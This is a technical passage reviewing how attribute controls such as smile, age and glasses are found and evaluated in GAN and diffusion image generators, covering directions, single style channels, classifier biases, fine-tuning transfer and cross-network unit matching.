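Suppose there are only two dimensions, with $n_{\text{age}} = (1, 0)$ and $n_{\text{glasses}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. One step along the glasses direction moves the code one unit further past the glasses boundary, but also 0.6 units towards old age. The dot product of the two vectors is 0.6, so the corrected direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) when rescaled to length one. A step along it does not change the age coordinate and gains 0.8 units on glasses, so it takes 1.25 steps to gain a full unit. To keep several attributes fixed at once, one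 subtracts the part of the glasses direction that lies in the space spanned by those attributes' directions.

The correction requires a longer edit when the directions for two attributes nearly coincide. If their product were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the edit would need 3.2 steps, and long edits tend to make faces look unrealistic. The correction also only guarantees that the code stays at the same distance from the fitted age boundary. The face may still age if that boundary is slightly wrong or if no flat boundary can capture how age depends on the code.

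Some attributes hardly need correcting. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, moved 2,000 faces from a Progressive GAN along each InterFaceGAN direction and recorded how classifier scores changed:

| Direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gender | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
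| Age | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Glasses | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Smile | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.60 |

The smile direction is very clean, although it mixes every coordinate of the code and this generator has no style channels. The glasses direction is poor. It changed apparent gender more than glasses, which is the kind of side effect the subtraction is meant to remove. The table covers only five attributes, but it shows that a direction across many variables need not be entangled.

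### Directions without labels

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, started from the codes themselves. They drew a million random vectors z, mapped them into W and ran a principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the first, and so on. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, an edit is

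$$w' = w + Vx$$

where each entry of x is a slider that starts at zero. The analysis takes about two minutes for a StyleGAN. A person then moves the sliders and names whatever changes.

The leading components often change several attributes at once. In the face model, the second component changes both head rotation and gender. Härkönen and colleagues therefore feed the shifted w to some layers and the original w to the rest. When only the first three layers receive the shift, the second component rotates the head with little other change. The eleventh component, applied to two middle layers, changes hair colour. Even that edit changes over a thousand style channels, whereas Wu and colleagues change one.

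BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs of a thousand categories of things, needs a different procedure because it has no W. Its z follows a normal distribution that looks the same from every angle, so an analysis of z would find nothing. Härkönen and colleagues instead analyse the activations y of the first linear layer and give each sample j a coordinate $x_j^k$ on component k. A least-squares fit then carries the component back to z:

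$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \big\| u\, x_j^k - z_j \big\|^2$$

The solution, $u_k$, is a sum of the random vectors, each weighted by how far it lies along the component. Adding a multiple of $u_k$ to z edits the image. BigGAN also feeds z into its later layers, so edits can be limited to some layers there too, although Härkönen and colleagues found the results subjectively more entangled than StyleGAN's.

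In their analysis of W, the first 100 components of the face model account for 85% of the variance, and the other 412 make small adjustments. Any two components share at most 0.3 bits of information, compared with 6.9 to 8.7 bits in each one alone, so they are close to independent. The distribution along each component has a single peak, with no separate clusters for faces with and without glasses. A component can still mix attributes, as the second one does with pose and gender. The analysis ranks directions by how much the codes vary along them, without using any information about what people see in the images.

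SeFa, the method that Shen and Zhou introduced, needs no samples either. It looks only at the weights that turn the code into styles. If A is the matrix of those weights, stacked over the chosen layers, then a step along n changes the styles by the same amount whatever the starting face:

$$A(w + \alpha n) + b = (Aw + b) + \alpha A n$$

SeFa looks for the directions to which the styles are most sensitive, meaning the unit vectors n that make An longest. These are the eigenvectors of $A^{\mathsf T}A$ with the largest eigenvalues, which a computer finds in under a second. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that this is roughly a principal component analysis of the weights. GANSpace analyses the codes instead, so it finds the directions in which they naturally vary.

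In a comparison on StyleGAN faces, people judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better than GANSpace in 59% of cases. But SeFa found no separate direction for glasses in the Progressive GAN. Its best candidate scored the same as its gender direction: 0.55 for gender, 0.46 for age and only 0.09 for glasses. According to Shen and Zhou, SeFa missed glasses because it looks for large variations, and the presence of glasses is not one. The search through single channels does not look for large variations, and it found four channels for glasses in StyleGAN2.

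### DCI scores for the four spaces

Before comparing edits, Wu and colleagues compared the spaces using DCI scores, which measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They drew 500,000 random vectors, generated an image from each, recorded its z, w and s vectors, and scored the images with 40 classifiers trained on CelebA. They used the 31 attributes that more than 5% of the faces had and more than 5% lacked. For each attribute, they took the 2% of faces with the highest scores and the 2% with the lowest, then used half of these faces to fit the DCI regressors and half to test them.

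Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment to test W+. In ordinary images every layer receives the same w, so a W+ code would be 18 copies of one vector. They therefore joined 18 different random vectors for each image. The resulting faces looked somewhat less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use.

| Images | Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
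| Ordinary, 31 attributes | Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary, 31 attributes | W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary, 31 attributes | S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mixed codes, 25 attributes | W+ | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Mixed codes, 25 attributes | S | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The table contains a separate ranking for each experiment, so the matching scores of 0.54 for W and W+ don't show that the two spaces are equally disentangled. StyleSpace scored 0.75 for disentanglement in one experiment and 0.63 in the other. The different images and attributes alone caused that change of 0.12, which is larger than StyleSpace's lead of 0.09 over W+. Within each experiment, all the spaces were tested on the same images, and StyleSpace scored highest both times.

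The DCI scores are less informative about directions, because they measure single coordinates. Nothing in StyleGAN2's design ties an attribute to one coordinate of w, so a lower score for W is expected. InterFaceGAN's smile direction could change only the smile even if no single coordinate of w controls just one attribute. The DCI comparison supports looking for controls among single style channels, but finding out whether such a control works better than a direction requires editing faces with both.

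### Gender, grey hair and lipstick

Wu and colleagues did this for gender, grey hair and lipstick, the attributes for which they had a control from all three methods. They scored the edits by attribute dependency (AD), comparing them at equal changes in the target classifier's logit, up to one standard deviation.

All three methods edited the same 3,000 faces. Wu and colleagues left out the quarter of faces that showed the target attribute least, because strengthening it in those faces was less likely to produce a realistic image. They also dropped any face where the search for the right edit strength failed after 20 attempts.

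The noise control, which changes only the generator's noise inputs, apparently moved the logits a good deal, since the plot includes it and the lowest label on the max-AD axis is 1.2 standard deviations. A fair part of any method's max-AD is therefore probably noise, and only the differences between methods are very informative.

Single channels had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every edit strength, and lower max-AD as well. The edited pictures are consistent with these scores. At a stronger setting of 1.5 standard deviations, InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit changed who the person appeared to be, and its grey-hair edit added wrinkles. GANSpace's lipstick edit lightened the face, and its grey-hair edit aged it.

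Wu and colleagues also ran FaceNet, a face-recognition network, on each face before and after the edit and measured the distance between the two results. Editing single channels changed identity least. I put more weight on this result than on the AD scores because FaceNet doesn't share the attribute classifiers' faults.

### What the attribute classifiers get wrong

The examples in Wu and colleagues' paper show those faults clearly. Their lipstick classifier usually recognises lipstick on women but may miss it on men, and their grey-hair classifier recognises grey hair on men but may miss it on women. The likely cause is the celebrity photographs used to train them. If hardly any men in a training set wear lipstick, a classifier can score well by treating a feminine face as part of the evidence for lipstick.

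Because of this, Wu and colleagues use only the change in a logit during the edit, not whether it counts as "yes" or "no". This removes any fixed offset between men and women, but the scale still varies from face to face. When they gradually removed lipstick from five faces, the logit changed by 1.4 on one face and by 5.8 on another. Using the same faces for every method helps, because each method is then measured on the same uneven scale.

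A change of apparent gender during the edit is harder to deal with. If a lipstick edit also makes a face more feminine, the lipstick classifier responds to both changes, so the edit reaches its required strength with less actual lipstick. A gender edit that leaves the lips unchanged can still register as a change in lipstick, which wrongly raises its AD.

The same bias can enter InterFaceGAN's directions through the labels. If nearly all the faces labelled as wearing lipstick are women, a boundary fitted to those labels will largely separate women from men. The single-channel search also began with examples that the classifiers had picked, but Wu and colleagues then checked the candidates and rejected those that changed other things. Some of the difference in AD may therefore come from this manual check rather than from using one channel.

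The classifiers do not detect some other side effects. Härkönen and colleagues noticed that pushing their gender edit far enough towards male seemed to put the person in front of a microphone. CelebA has no label for microphones, so AD would not count this change.

The test also leaves out faces on which an edit fails, because it keeps only those for which the program found a suitable edit strength. Härkönen and colleagues report that GANSpace's lipstick edit has little or no effect on male faces. The lipstick comparison may therefore have left out many male faces, including the cases where the methods differ most.

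### Whether one channel is better than several

The sample of three attributes is small and not random. For each attribute, a single channel had already ranked first in the search and passed visual inspection, so the test compared channels known to work with directions for the same attributes. It didn't include big noses or chubby faces, for which Wu and colleagues found no clean channel. When describing the test, they also don't mention InterFaceGAN's subtraction step, which might have removed some of the wrinkles from its grey-hair edit.

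The test also changed two things at once, because the single channels were in StyleSpace and both rival methods worked through W or W+. A step in W generally can't change one style without changing others. A direction in StyleSpace can, because it can have any number of nonzero entries, including just one. The best direction in StyleSpace must therefore be at least as good as the best single channel, but its practical value depends on whether anyone can find it.

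*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* provides a more direct comparison, since both of its methods edit StyleSpace. One changes a single channel. The other changes several channels in the same layer, in proportion to how strongly a classifier responds to each. The score is the change in the target divided by the average change in the other attributes, so higher is better:

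| Attribute | Single channel | Several channels |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 7.31 | 7.4 |
| Smiling | 8.42 | 8.88 |
| Black hair | 8.03 | 9.61 |
| Gender | 4.54 | 4.39 |
| Goatee | 6.20 | 3.50 |

The last figure is probably a mistake, because the two changes printed beside it give 5.65. With either value, changing several channels scores better on three attributes and worse on two, mostly by small margins. The scores come from only 20 to 50 faces per attribute, and the edits differed in strength. Those with several channels moved the target 1.2 to 2.8 times as far as those with a single channel. For glasses, changing several channels roughly doubled the effect, and the changes to other attributes grew roughly in proportion.

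Adding channels doesn't always help. The same paper shows a grey-hair edit that went wrong with several channels, and it recommends a single channel wherever one is enough. The text-guided search by Kocasarı and colleagues has a related problem. Unless corrected, a direction that applies makeup also tends to make the face younger, so they penalise changes of identity.

Removing the channels that most affect other attributes can give a cleaner direction. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022) trains a small network to predict an attribute from the code and follows its gradient, which can point a different way for each face. To add glasses, it leaves out the 200 channels that matter most for gender, the 100 that matter most for smiling and the 250 that matter most for age. The paper concludes that this can separate attributes even when they are strongly correlated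 in the training data. Smile edits changed the target without changing the other three attributes 94% of the time, compared with 72% for glasses, 72% for gender and 65% for age. Smiling was also easy to edit with InterFaceGAN and with single channels.

Human raters have favoured single channels over unsupervised directions. Simsar and colleagues asked people to rate edits from 1 to 5 for how disentangled they looked, and their style channels scored 49% higher than the better of GANSpace and SeFa. Human ratings avoid the classifiers' biases, but the raters saw each method's top ten directions, which don't control the same attributes. A leading principal component changes much of the picture by design, so it was bound to look less disentangled than a channel that changes only the hair.

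The later comparisons give little reason to think that one channel is inherently cleaner than a careful combination of channels. Restricting an edit to one channel is useful mainly because it limits what a search can pick up from biased labels. A direction fitted to faces with glasses can include channels for wrinkles and beards, which an edit to a single glasses channel leaves unchanged. The restriction has little downside when an attribute has its own channel, but it rules out any good edit when no such channel exists.

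### Why age takes several channels

Age is the clearest example of an attribute that involves several channels. According to Kocasarı and colleagues, changing it typically takes a combination of channels, such as the ones for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses that Wu and colleagues had found separately.

Wrinkles and grey hair help make a face look old, but glasses only tend to accompany age, and a person who asks for an older version of a portrait probably doesn't want glasses added. A classifier trained on photographs can't make this distinction, because all three features help predict a person's age. Someone who builds an age control from separate channels can leave the glasses channel out.

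Making a face look older involves deciding how much of each sign of age to add. Suppose a classifier's age score rises by 1 for each unit of grey hair and by 1.5 for each unit of wrinkles. Adding three units of grey hair, two units of wrinkles, or one and a half units of grey hair with one of wrinkles would each raise the score by 3. The three faces would look old in different ways, but the score can't be used to choose between them. A single direction fixes the proportions, so everyone ages in the same way. *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space* (2022) avoids this by giving an attribute a subspace with one or more dimensions, in which a user can choose among several directions.

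AD is a poor measure of such edits. Grey hair is one of the other attributes it scores, so an edit that ages someone convincingly gets a worse result than one that changes the age classifier's output but leaves the hair brown. A low AD is desirable for lipstick, which can change alone, but a realistic change of age must also change some of the other scores.

The right proportions also depend on the face. GANSpace reports that its direction for wrinkles ages adults but has no significant effect on a child. Similarly, every combination of its age and masculinity controls worked except the one for a masculine child, which the generator did not produce.

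## Whether the controls carry over to other datasets and other GANs

The smile and glasses channels come from one network trained on aligned portraits. Saying that they carry over to another network could mean that channel 501 of layer 6 makes faces smile there too, that the other network has a smile channel under a different number, or only that the same search would work on it. These claims need different evidence, because a new network may have a good smile channel even if channel 501 does nothing useful in it, and a search may miss a channel that exists.

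### Faces, cars and bedrooms

Wu and colleagues ran their region search, which looks for channels whose effect stays in one part of the picture, on three StyleGAN2 models:

| Training photographs | Resolution | Locally active channels | Share | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 1024 × 1024 | 1,871 of 6,048 | 30.9% | Clothes 35%, hair 21% |
| Cars (LSUN) | 512 × 384 | 913 of 5,952 | 15.3% | Car windows 33%, wheels 27% |
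| Bedrooms (LSUN) | 128 × 128 | 421 of 5,376 | 7.8% | Beds 28%, paintings 28% |

The search found controls in the face, bedroom and car models, and some of those outside faces are as specific as the smile channel. In the bedroom model, one channel turns on a lamp and another changes the colour of the floor. In the car model, one channel changes the headlights and another changes the trees. But the share of channels that are local is four times as high in the face model as in the bedroom model, and Wu and colleagues did not test why.

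The face model's higher resolution gives it more channels, but that explains little of the difference. It has 672 style channels at its three finest resolutions, which the bedroom model lacks. Even if all 672 were locally active, so would be 1,199 of the face model's other 5,376 channels, or 22%, which is still almost three times the bedroom figure. Resolution could also matter because small, blurry pictures are harder to divide into regions.

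The segmentation networks also differed. For faces, Wu and colleagues used one trained on labelled faces. For cars and bedrooms, they used a general network that recognises many kinds of objects and materials, and Bau and colleagues had found many mistakes in the labels this kind of network produces. If the network labels the same painting as a window in some images, a channel that controls paintings may not consistently match one region.

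Alignment is the most obvious difference between the face photographs and the others, but the search does not directly require it. The program locates the regions separately in each image, so a channel that changes beds can qualify wherever the bed is. Alignment is more likely to matter during training, when it may help units specialise. It also can't explain why the share for cars is twice that of bedrooms, since neither collection is aligned, and the same segmentation network labelled both.

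Scene variety could explain that gap, partly because of how channels are counted. A channel must match the same region in most of the images, so one that controls something found in fewer than half of the bedrooms cannot count, however precise it is. The published breakdown of the 421 bedroom channels has no category for lamps or walls, although Wu and colleagues show single channels that turn on a lamp and recolour a wall. The count may therefore leave out some real controls or assign them to the wrong region.

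The counts also depend heavily on the cut-off. *StyleAlign* (Wu, Nitzan and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on fine-tuning, required the same region to win in 75% of images instead of 50%. On what appears to be the same face model, this left 260 channels in eight regions, compared with about 1,700 in those regions under the original rule. Clothing channels fell from about 650 to 34. The 31% figure is useful for comparing models under one rule, but it isn't a fixed property of the face model.

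### Fine-tuning a face model

*StyleAlign* studies what happens to the channels of a trained face generator during fine-tuning, which is further training on different pictures. The original network is called the parent and the new one the child. Fine-tuning can change every weight, but it starts from the parent's weights instead of random ones, so a channel may keep both its number and its function.

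To find out which parts of the network had changed, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues put the parent's weights back into one component of the child at a time. Restoring the convolutional layers, which generate the image, changed the pictures most. Restoring the mapping network, which computes w, had little effect. The affine maps, which compute the styles, had changed noticeably only when the child's subject was far from the parent's. They also fed the same random vectors to both networks and compared the resulting w. The average difference per coordinate was 0.03 for a child trained on cartoon faces, 0.06 for painted portraits and 0.16 for dogs, compared with 0.39 for a second face model trained separately. A child trained on faces therefore computes nearly the same styles as its parent and differs mainly in how its convolutional layers turn them into an image.

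Controls found in the parent worked unchanged in the cartoon and portrait models. These included single channels for bangs, smiling and the direction of gaze, as well as directions in W for pose, age and gender. This evidence consists of edited pictures. For a numerical test, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues ran the region search separately on parent and child and counted the channels that acted on the same region in both. They did the same for a face model that they had fine-tuned on dogs and then again on faces, and for a face model trained from a different random start:

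| Region | Local channels in the parent | Same channel and region after training on portraits | Same after dogs, then faces again | Local channels in a separately trained face model | Same channel and region in that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 19 | 15 | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Eyes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Ears | 41 | 16 | 20 | 44 | 0 |
| Nose | 21 | 14 | 8 | 19 | 0 |
| Mouth | 32 | 6 | 11 | 28 | 1 |
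| Neck | 46 | 18 | 15 | 43 | 1 |
| Clothes | 34 | 13 | 19 | 32 | 1 |
| Hair | 62 | 10 | 33 | 85 | 2 |
| Total | 260 | 96 | 117 | 278 | 5 |

In the portrait model, 96 of the 260 channels kept their region, and none moved to a different one. The other 164 no longer passed the test for acting locally. They may still have the same function, since a channel fails the test even if it falls just below the 75% cut-off. The portrait model had only ten local hair channels, and all ten were also hair channels in the parent model.

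The numbers measure where a channel acts but not what it does. A channel that switched from controlling smiles to controlling lipstick would still count as a mouth channel, so one also has to look at the edited pictures.

### Dogs, churches and upside-down faces

The channels for lipstick, beards and glasses, which dogs don't have, had no visible effect in the dog model. Only two of the 41 ear channels kept a similar function. Other controls had an equivalent in dogs. Those for hair colour and curliness changed the colour and curliness of the fur, the control for hair length changed the length of the ears, and some channels for clothes acted on the dog's torso.

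Many of the inactive controls came back when Wu, Nitzan and colleagues retrained the dog model on faces, with 20 of the 41 ear channels acting on ears again. They conclude that fine-tuning on dogs had hidden these controls without erasing them. It is unlikely that the network learned new ear controls that happened to end up in the same channels, because none of the ear channels in the separately trained face model matched.

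Most of the correspondence disappears when the new subject is less similar to the original. In a model fine-tuned from faces to churches, the direction for head pose turned the building, but most other directions did nothing. Oddly, though, a direction for beards affected the number of trees, and one for black hair darkened the church. These directions change many channels at once, so the results do not show that any single channel for beards came to control trees.

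A channel could keep its function after fine-tuning because the network ties it to a concept, or just because the relevant feature is still in the same place. To distinguish these explanations, Wu, Nitzan and colleagues fine-tuned a 256 by 256 face model on three altered versions of its own training photographs and followed five channels. When they shifted the faces 60 pixels to the right, all five channels kept their function. When they shifted the faces down by the same amount, all but the lipstick channel did. When they turned the faces upside down, only two channels kept their function, one for gaze and one for blond hair.

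They stress that 11 of the 15 cases survived, so position can't explain everything. But most of the channels failed on upside-down faces, the hardest test. The gaze channel was also easier to carry over than the others, because the eyes in an aligned portrait are near the middle of the picture and hardly move when it is turned over. The most telling result is that channel 6/501, which controls smiling in the parent, controlled a receding hairline in the upside-down model, because the forehead was now roughly where the mouth had been. The smile channel is thus partly a control for a place in the picture, at least in the sense that this place influenced its new function.

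### A second training run

Nothing makes channel numbers match between networks that start from different random weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their styles and all their connections, would exchange their channel numbers without changing the generator's images. The five matches in the last column of the table are consistent with this. About two would occur by chance if local channels were spread evenly over the whole network, and more should occur in practice because most local channels are in the middle layers.

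The same table is more encouraging about the concepts, because the two face models have similar numbers of local channels in each region: 41 and 44 for ears, 32 and 28 for the mouth, and five each for the eyes. Outside hair, the counts never differ by more than four. The region search therefore worked on both training runs and found about the same number of local controls in each. Wu, Nitzan and colleagues present this comparison only as evidence that unrelated models share few channel numbers, but it also repeats the region search across seeds on a small scale.

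This comparison did not repeat the search for smiling and glasses, and neither *StyleSpace Analysis* nor *StyleAlign* reports whether the second face model has one smile channel, several or none. The similar counts make it likely that a retrained network would have some channels for the mouth, but they don't show that one of them would widen a smile without changing anything else. Two runs are also very few, given how much the seed mattered in the 12,600 models that Locatello and colleagues trained.

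### Training a generator with a classifier

An ordinary generator learns only what it needs to make convincing pictures, which may not include the details someone wants to control. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Explaining in Style* with StylEx, a system designed to show what an image classifier relies on. For example, StylEx might show that larger pupils make a cat-versus-dog classifier less likely to label an image "cat".

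StylEx trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with an encoder, which turns a photograph x into a code w. The generator receives w and the classifier's output C(x), and is trained to reproduce the photograph. In addition to the usual adversarial loss, training penalises differences between the original and the copy, and between the classifier's outputs for the two. The second penalty discourages the generator from leaving out small details that affect the classifier's output.

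The search, called AttFind, then tests every style channel s in both directions d on a set of images that the classifier does not assign to class y. It measures the average change in the classifier's score for y:

$$\bar\Delta_{s,d} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[C_y(\tilde x_{s,d}) - C_y(x)\big]$$

Here $\tilde x_{s,d}$ is the image after the change. AttFind picks the channel with the largest effect, sets aside the images whose score that channel raised by more than a threshold, and repeats the search on the rest. This favours channels that matter for images the earlier ones didn't affect. AttFind discards as inconsistent any channel that raises the score in both directions.

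Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues compared AttFind with the example search that found the smile channel by asking how often changing at most ten channels could reverse the classifier's verdict on 1,000 images:

| Classifier | Example search, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 17% | 93% | 94% |
| Perceived gender | 14% | 83% | 83% |
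| Healthy or sick leaf | 15% | 58% | 91% |
| Species of wild cat | 12% | 19% | 67% |
| Cat or dog | 1% | 16% | 25% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first two columns differ mainly in the search method. On faces, the example search reversed about one verdict in six and AttFind reversed most of them, so the ordinary generator already had the relevant channels. However, the test favours AttFind, which selects channels for the same effect that the test measures.

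The last two columns compare generators trained with and without the classifier. Training with it made almost no difference for faces but a large one for wild cats, leaves and retinas. The ordinary generator drew only healthy retinas, so no search could find a control for disease in it. StylEx's success here is not evidence that such controls arise by themselves, because its generator received the classifier's output as an input to every style, and training rewarded it for drawing whatever that output depended on.

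A channel might change a classifier's output through patterns that mean nothing to people, so Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues ran a user study. Participants saw two animations of one channel's effect, then tried to identify the same channel from two more animations. They were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 92% for leaves and 93% for cats and dogs, where chance was 50%. For channels from the example search, accuracy ranged from 65% to 91%. Another group described each effect in up to four words. All of them used "glasses" for the leading channel of the perceived-age classifier, which suggests that this classifier, too, relied on glasses as a sign of age.

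### Medical images

The retinal classifier detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina caused by diabetes. Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues report that the leading channels for this classifier, and for the one that detects sick leaves, match known signs of disease. They based this on published descriptions of the diseases; their user study did not include the retinal images. They also warn that an edited image shows what changes the classifier's output, and that this may reflect a bias in its training rather than a real sign of disease.

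A later project applied StylEx to photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. According to *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of medical uses, the project aimed to find visible features that correlate with demographic information and with conditions elsewhere in the body, including features that experts might not readily notice. Researchers could then form hypotheses about why the features matter. According to the review, the method is not designed to infer causes, and experts from several disciplines need to consider the attributes carefully because social and cultural factors can also produce a correlation. Editing a style channel changes the classifier's output, but this does not show that the feature is related to the patient's disease.

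### StyleGAN3

NVIDIA substantially redesigned its next generator, StyleGAN3, which made it a test of whether StyleSpace would still work. In StyleGAN2, textures such as hair tend to stick to fixed positions in the picture while the face moves, which looks wrong in video. StyleGAN3 replaces the fixed starting block with wave patterns that can shift and rotate, and the later layers carry the movement through to the picture. It has 16 layers whatever the size of the output image, and the 1024 by 1024 model has 9,894 style channels.

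Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, repeated the DCI measurements on two StyleGAN3 models. One had learned from aligned portraits and the other from portraits in which faces were off-centre or tilted:

| Generator | W, disentanglement | W, completeness | StyleSpace, disentanglement | StyleSpace, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, aligned faces | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
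| StyleGAN3, aligned faces | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| StyleGAN3, unaligned faces | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

W was more entangled in StyleGAN3 than in StyleGAN2, and StyleSpace remained less entangled than W. In the aligned StyleGAN3 model, StyleSpace scored higher on disentanglement than in StyleGAN2 but lower on completeness, so each channel was more closely tied to one attribute, but each attribute involved more channels.

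The last row is some evidence against alignment as the main explanation for the gap between faces and bedrooms. If StyleSpace depended on mouths and eyes always being in the same place, its scores should have fallen sharply in the unaligned model, but disentanglement fell by 0.10 and completeness rose by 0.09. The evidence is not decisive, because the unaligned photographs still contain faces of similar size and are far less varied than bedrooms. The classifiers also couldn't score tilted faces reliably, so Alaluf and colleagues straightened the faces before measuring, by replacing the code for the first layer with its average.

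The edits broadly agree with the scores. A smile direction in the unaligned model's W space also changed other features. Edits in W+, even along curved paths, often altered the background when only the expression or hairstyle should have changed. StyleCLIP directions in StyleSpace preserved the background and the person's identity much better. They also worked on models of animal faces and landscapes, where edits kept features such as a lake or a road in place.

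Alaluf and colleagues judged these edits by eye. A StyleCLIP direction usually combines several channels, so the pictures show that this search and StyleSpace still work in StyleGAN3, but they don't show that StyleGAN3 has a single channel for smiling. Channel numbers from StyleGAN2 can't be reused in StyleGAN3 because its layers are different.

### Matching units across networks

Landscapes are more varied than faces, but some GANs generate a thousand kinds of thing. BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL were trained on ImageNet, which includes images of dogs, churches and cups of coffee. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for units in such generators that respond to the same things as units in networks that analyse images. They compared three GAN designs with five analysing networks, which were trained with category labels, with captions, or on images alone.

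They had a GAN generate 1,600 images, ran each image through the analysing networks, and compared every unit's activation map with every other's, after resizing the maps to match. The similarity of units u and v is the correlation of their activations over all images i and positions p:

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{i,p}(u_{i,p}-\bar u)(v_{i,p}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,p}(u_{i,p}-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,p}(v_{i,p}-\bar v)^2}}$$

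Two units from different networks match if each is among the five units in its own network that are most similar to the other. A unit in the GAN counts as shared by all the networks only if it has a match in every one of them. Several units in one GAN may respond to the same thing, so a final step groups units whose maps are similar.

The method typically found about 50 shared concepts for each dataset or category. For pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and also outlines, shading and skin tone. The method uses no list of named classes, so unlike *GAN Dissection* it can find concepts that nobody thought to label. Fifty is few compared with the thousands of units in a generator, but the method only counts concepts that appear in every network.

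This is evidence, though only correlational, that the same concept can have its own unit in very different networks. One shared unit responded to dogs' tongues. In both StyleGAN-XL and one of the analysing networks, it was also active where the tongue would normally be in a picture of a dog with its mouth closed. So two networks can share a unit that responds to an object's surroundings as well as the object.

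The editing results are also weaker than they look. Bau and colleagues had removed trees by switching units off, but direct changes to units produced visible faults in large, varied GANs. To remove beer from a glass and food from a plate, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues instead made a target copy of the chosen unit's activation map with lower values, then searched for a new random input vector that would produce a map close to it. A new vector changes units throughout the network, so the edit shows that the unit's activity is correlated with the food, but not that the unit produces it. Single-unit control may be harder in generators of this kind, even when their units match recognisable concepts.

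The method could not match two GANs directly, because it is hard to make both generate the same picture, and it failed on the diffusion models of the time. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) have since found matches between analysing networks and diffusion models that generate an image in one step. They used a stricter rule that counts two neurons as a match only if each is the other's single best match. Larger networks shared more neurons, but doubling the number of neurons gave only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many shared ones.

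A rule based on best matches will always produce some pairs by accident. When Dravid, Bahri and colleagues scrambled the positions in one network, so that real matches became impossible, 20 to 100 pairs remained. They also compared networks that differed only in their random seed, but these were language models, not image generators. In the largest pair of networks, with 98,304 neurons each, 5,178 neurons (about 5%) had a match.

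## Directions for smiling, age and glasses in diffusion models

The search that found StyleGAN2's smile channel does not transfer directly to a diffusion model, because each unit takes a new value at each of many steps. Adding a smile requires choosing which layer to change, at which steps, and by how much at each step.

Text-to-image models add a further complication, because the starting noise and the prompt both shape the picture. *SCALEX* (2025) says that directions are harder to find in diffusion models than in GANs because of the repeated steps and multiple inputs. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced computations inside FLUX.1, a transformer-based diffusion model, and found that early steps depended more on the prompt and later steps more on the image formed so far. The same change to the same layer may therefore have different effects at early and late steps.

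### Shifting the narrowest layer of the U-Net

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited faces by changing the activations of one layer of a U-Net without changing its weights. They chose the layer at the network's narrowest point, where the grid is coarsest, and call its activation space h-space. In their models it has 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the network's noise prediction for a 256 by 256 picture. Changes to earlier layers had too little effect, and changes to later ones had too much or distorted the picture.

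They used a sampling method called DDIM, which adds no fresh noise. The same starting noise then always gives the same picture, and one can run the process backwards to find the noise that reproduces a real photograph. Each step combines two terms, both of which contain the predicted noise ε:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

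$P_t$ is the current estimate of the finished picture, and $D_t$ puts back the amount of noise that the next step expects. Now suppose an edit shifts the predicted noise by Δε. The shift lowers the first term and raises the second, so most of it cancels:

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

With $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.5$ and $\alpha_t = 0.99$, the two parts are 0.707 and 0.714. The picture moves by only 0.007 times the shift. Kwon and colleagues therefore run the network with and without the edit, and use the edited prediction in the first term only:

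$$\tilde x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t \mid h_t + \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

In the example, this asymmetric update makes the effect of a given shift in the predicted noise about 100 times larger at that step.

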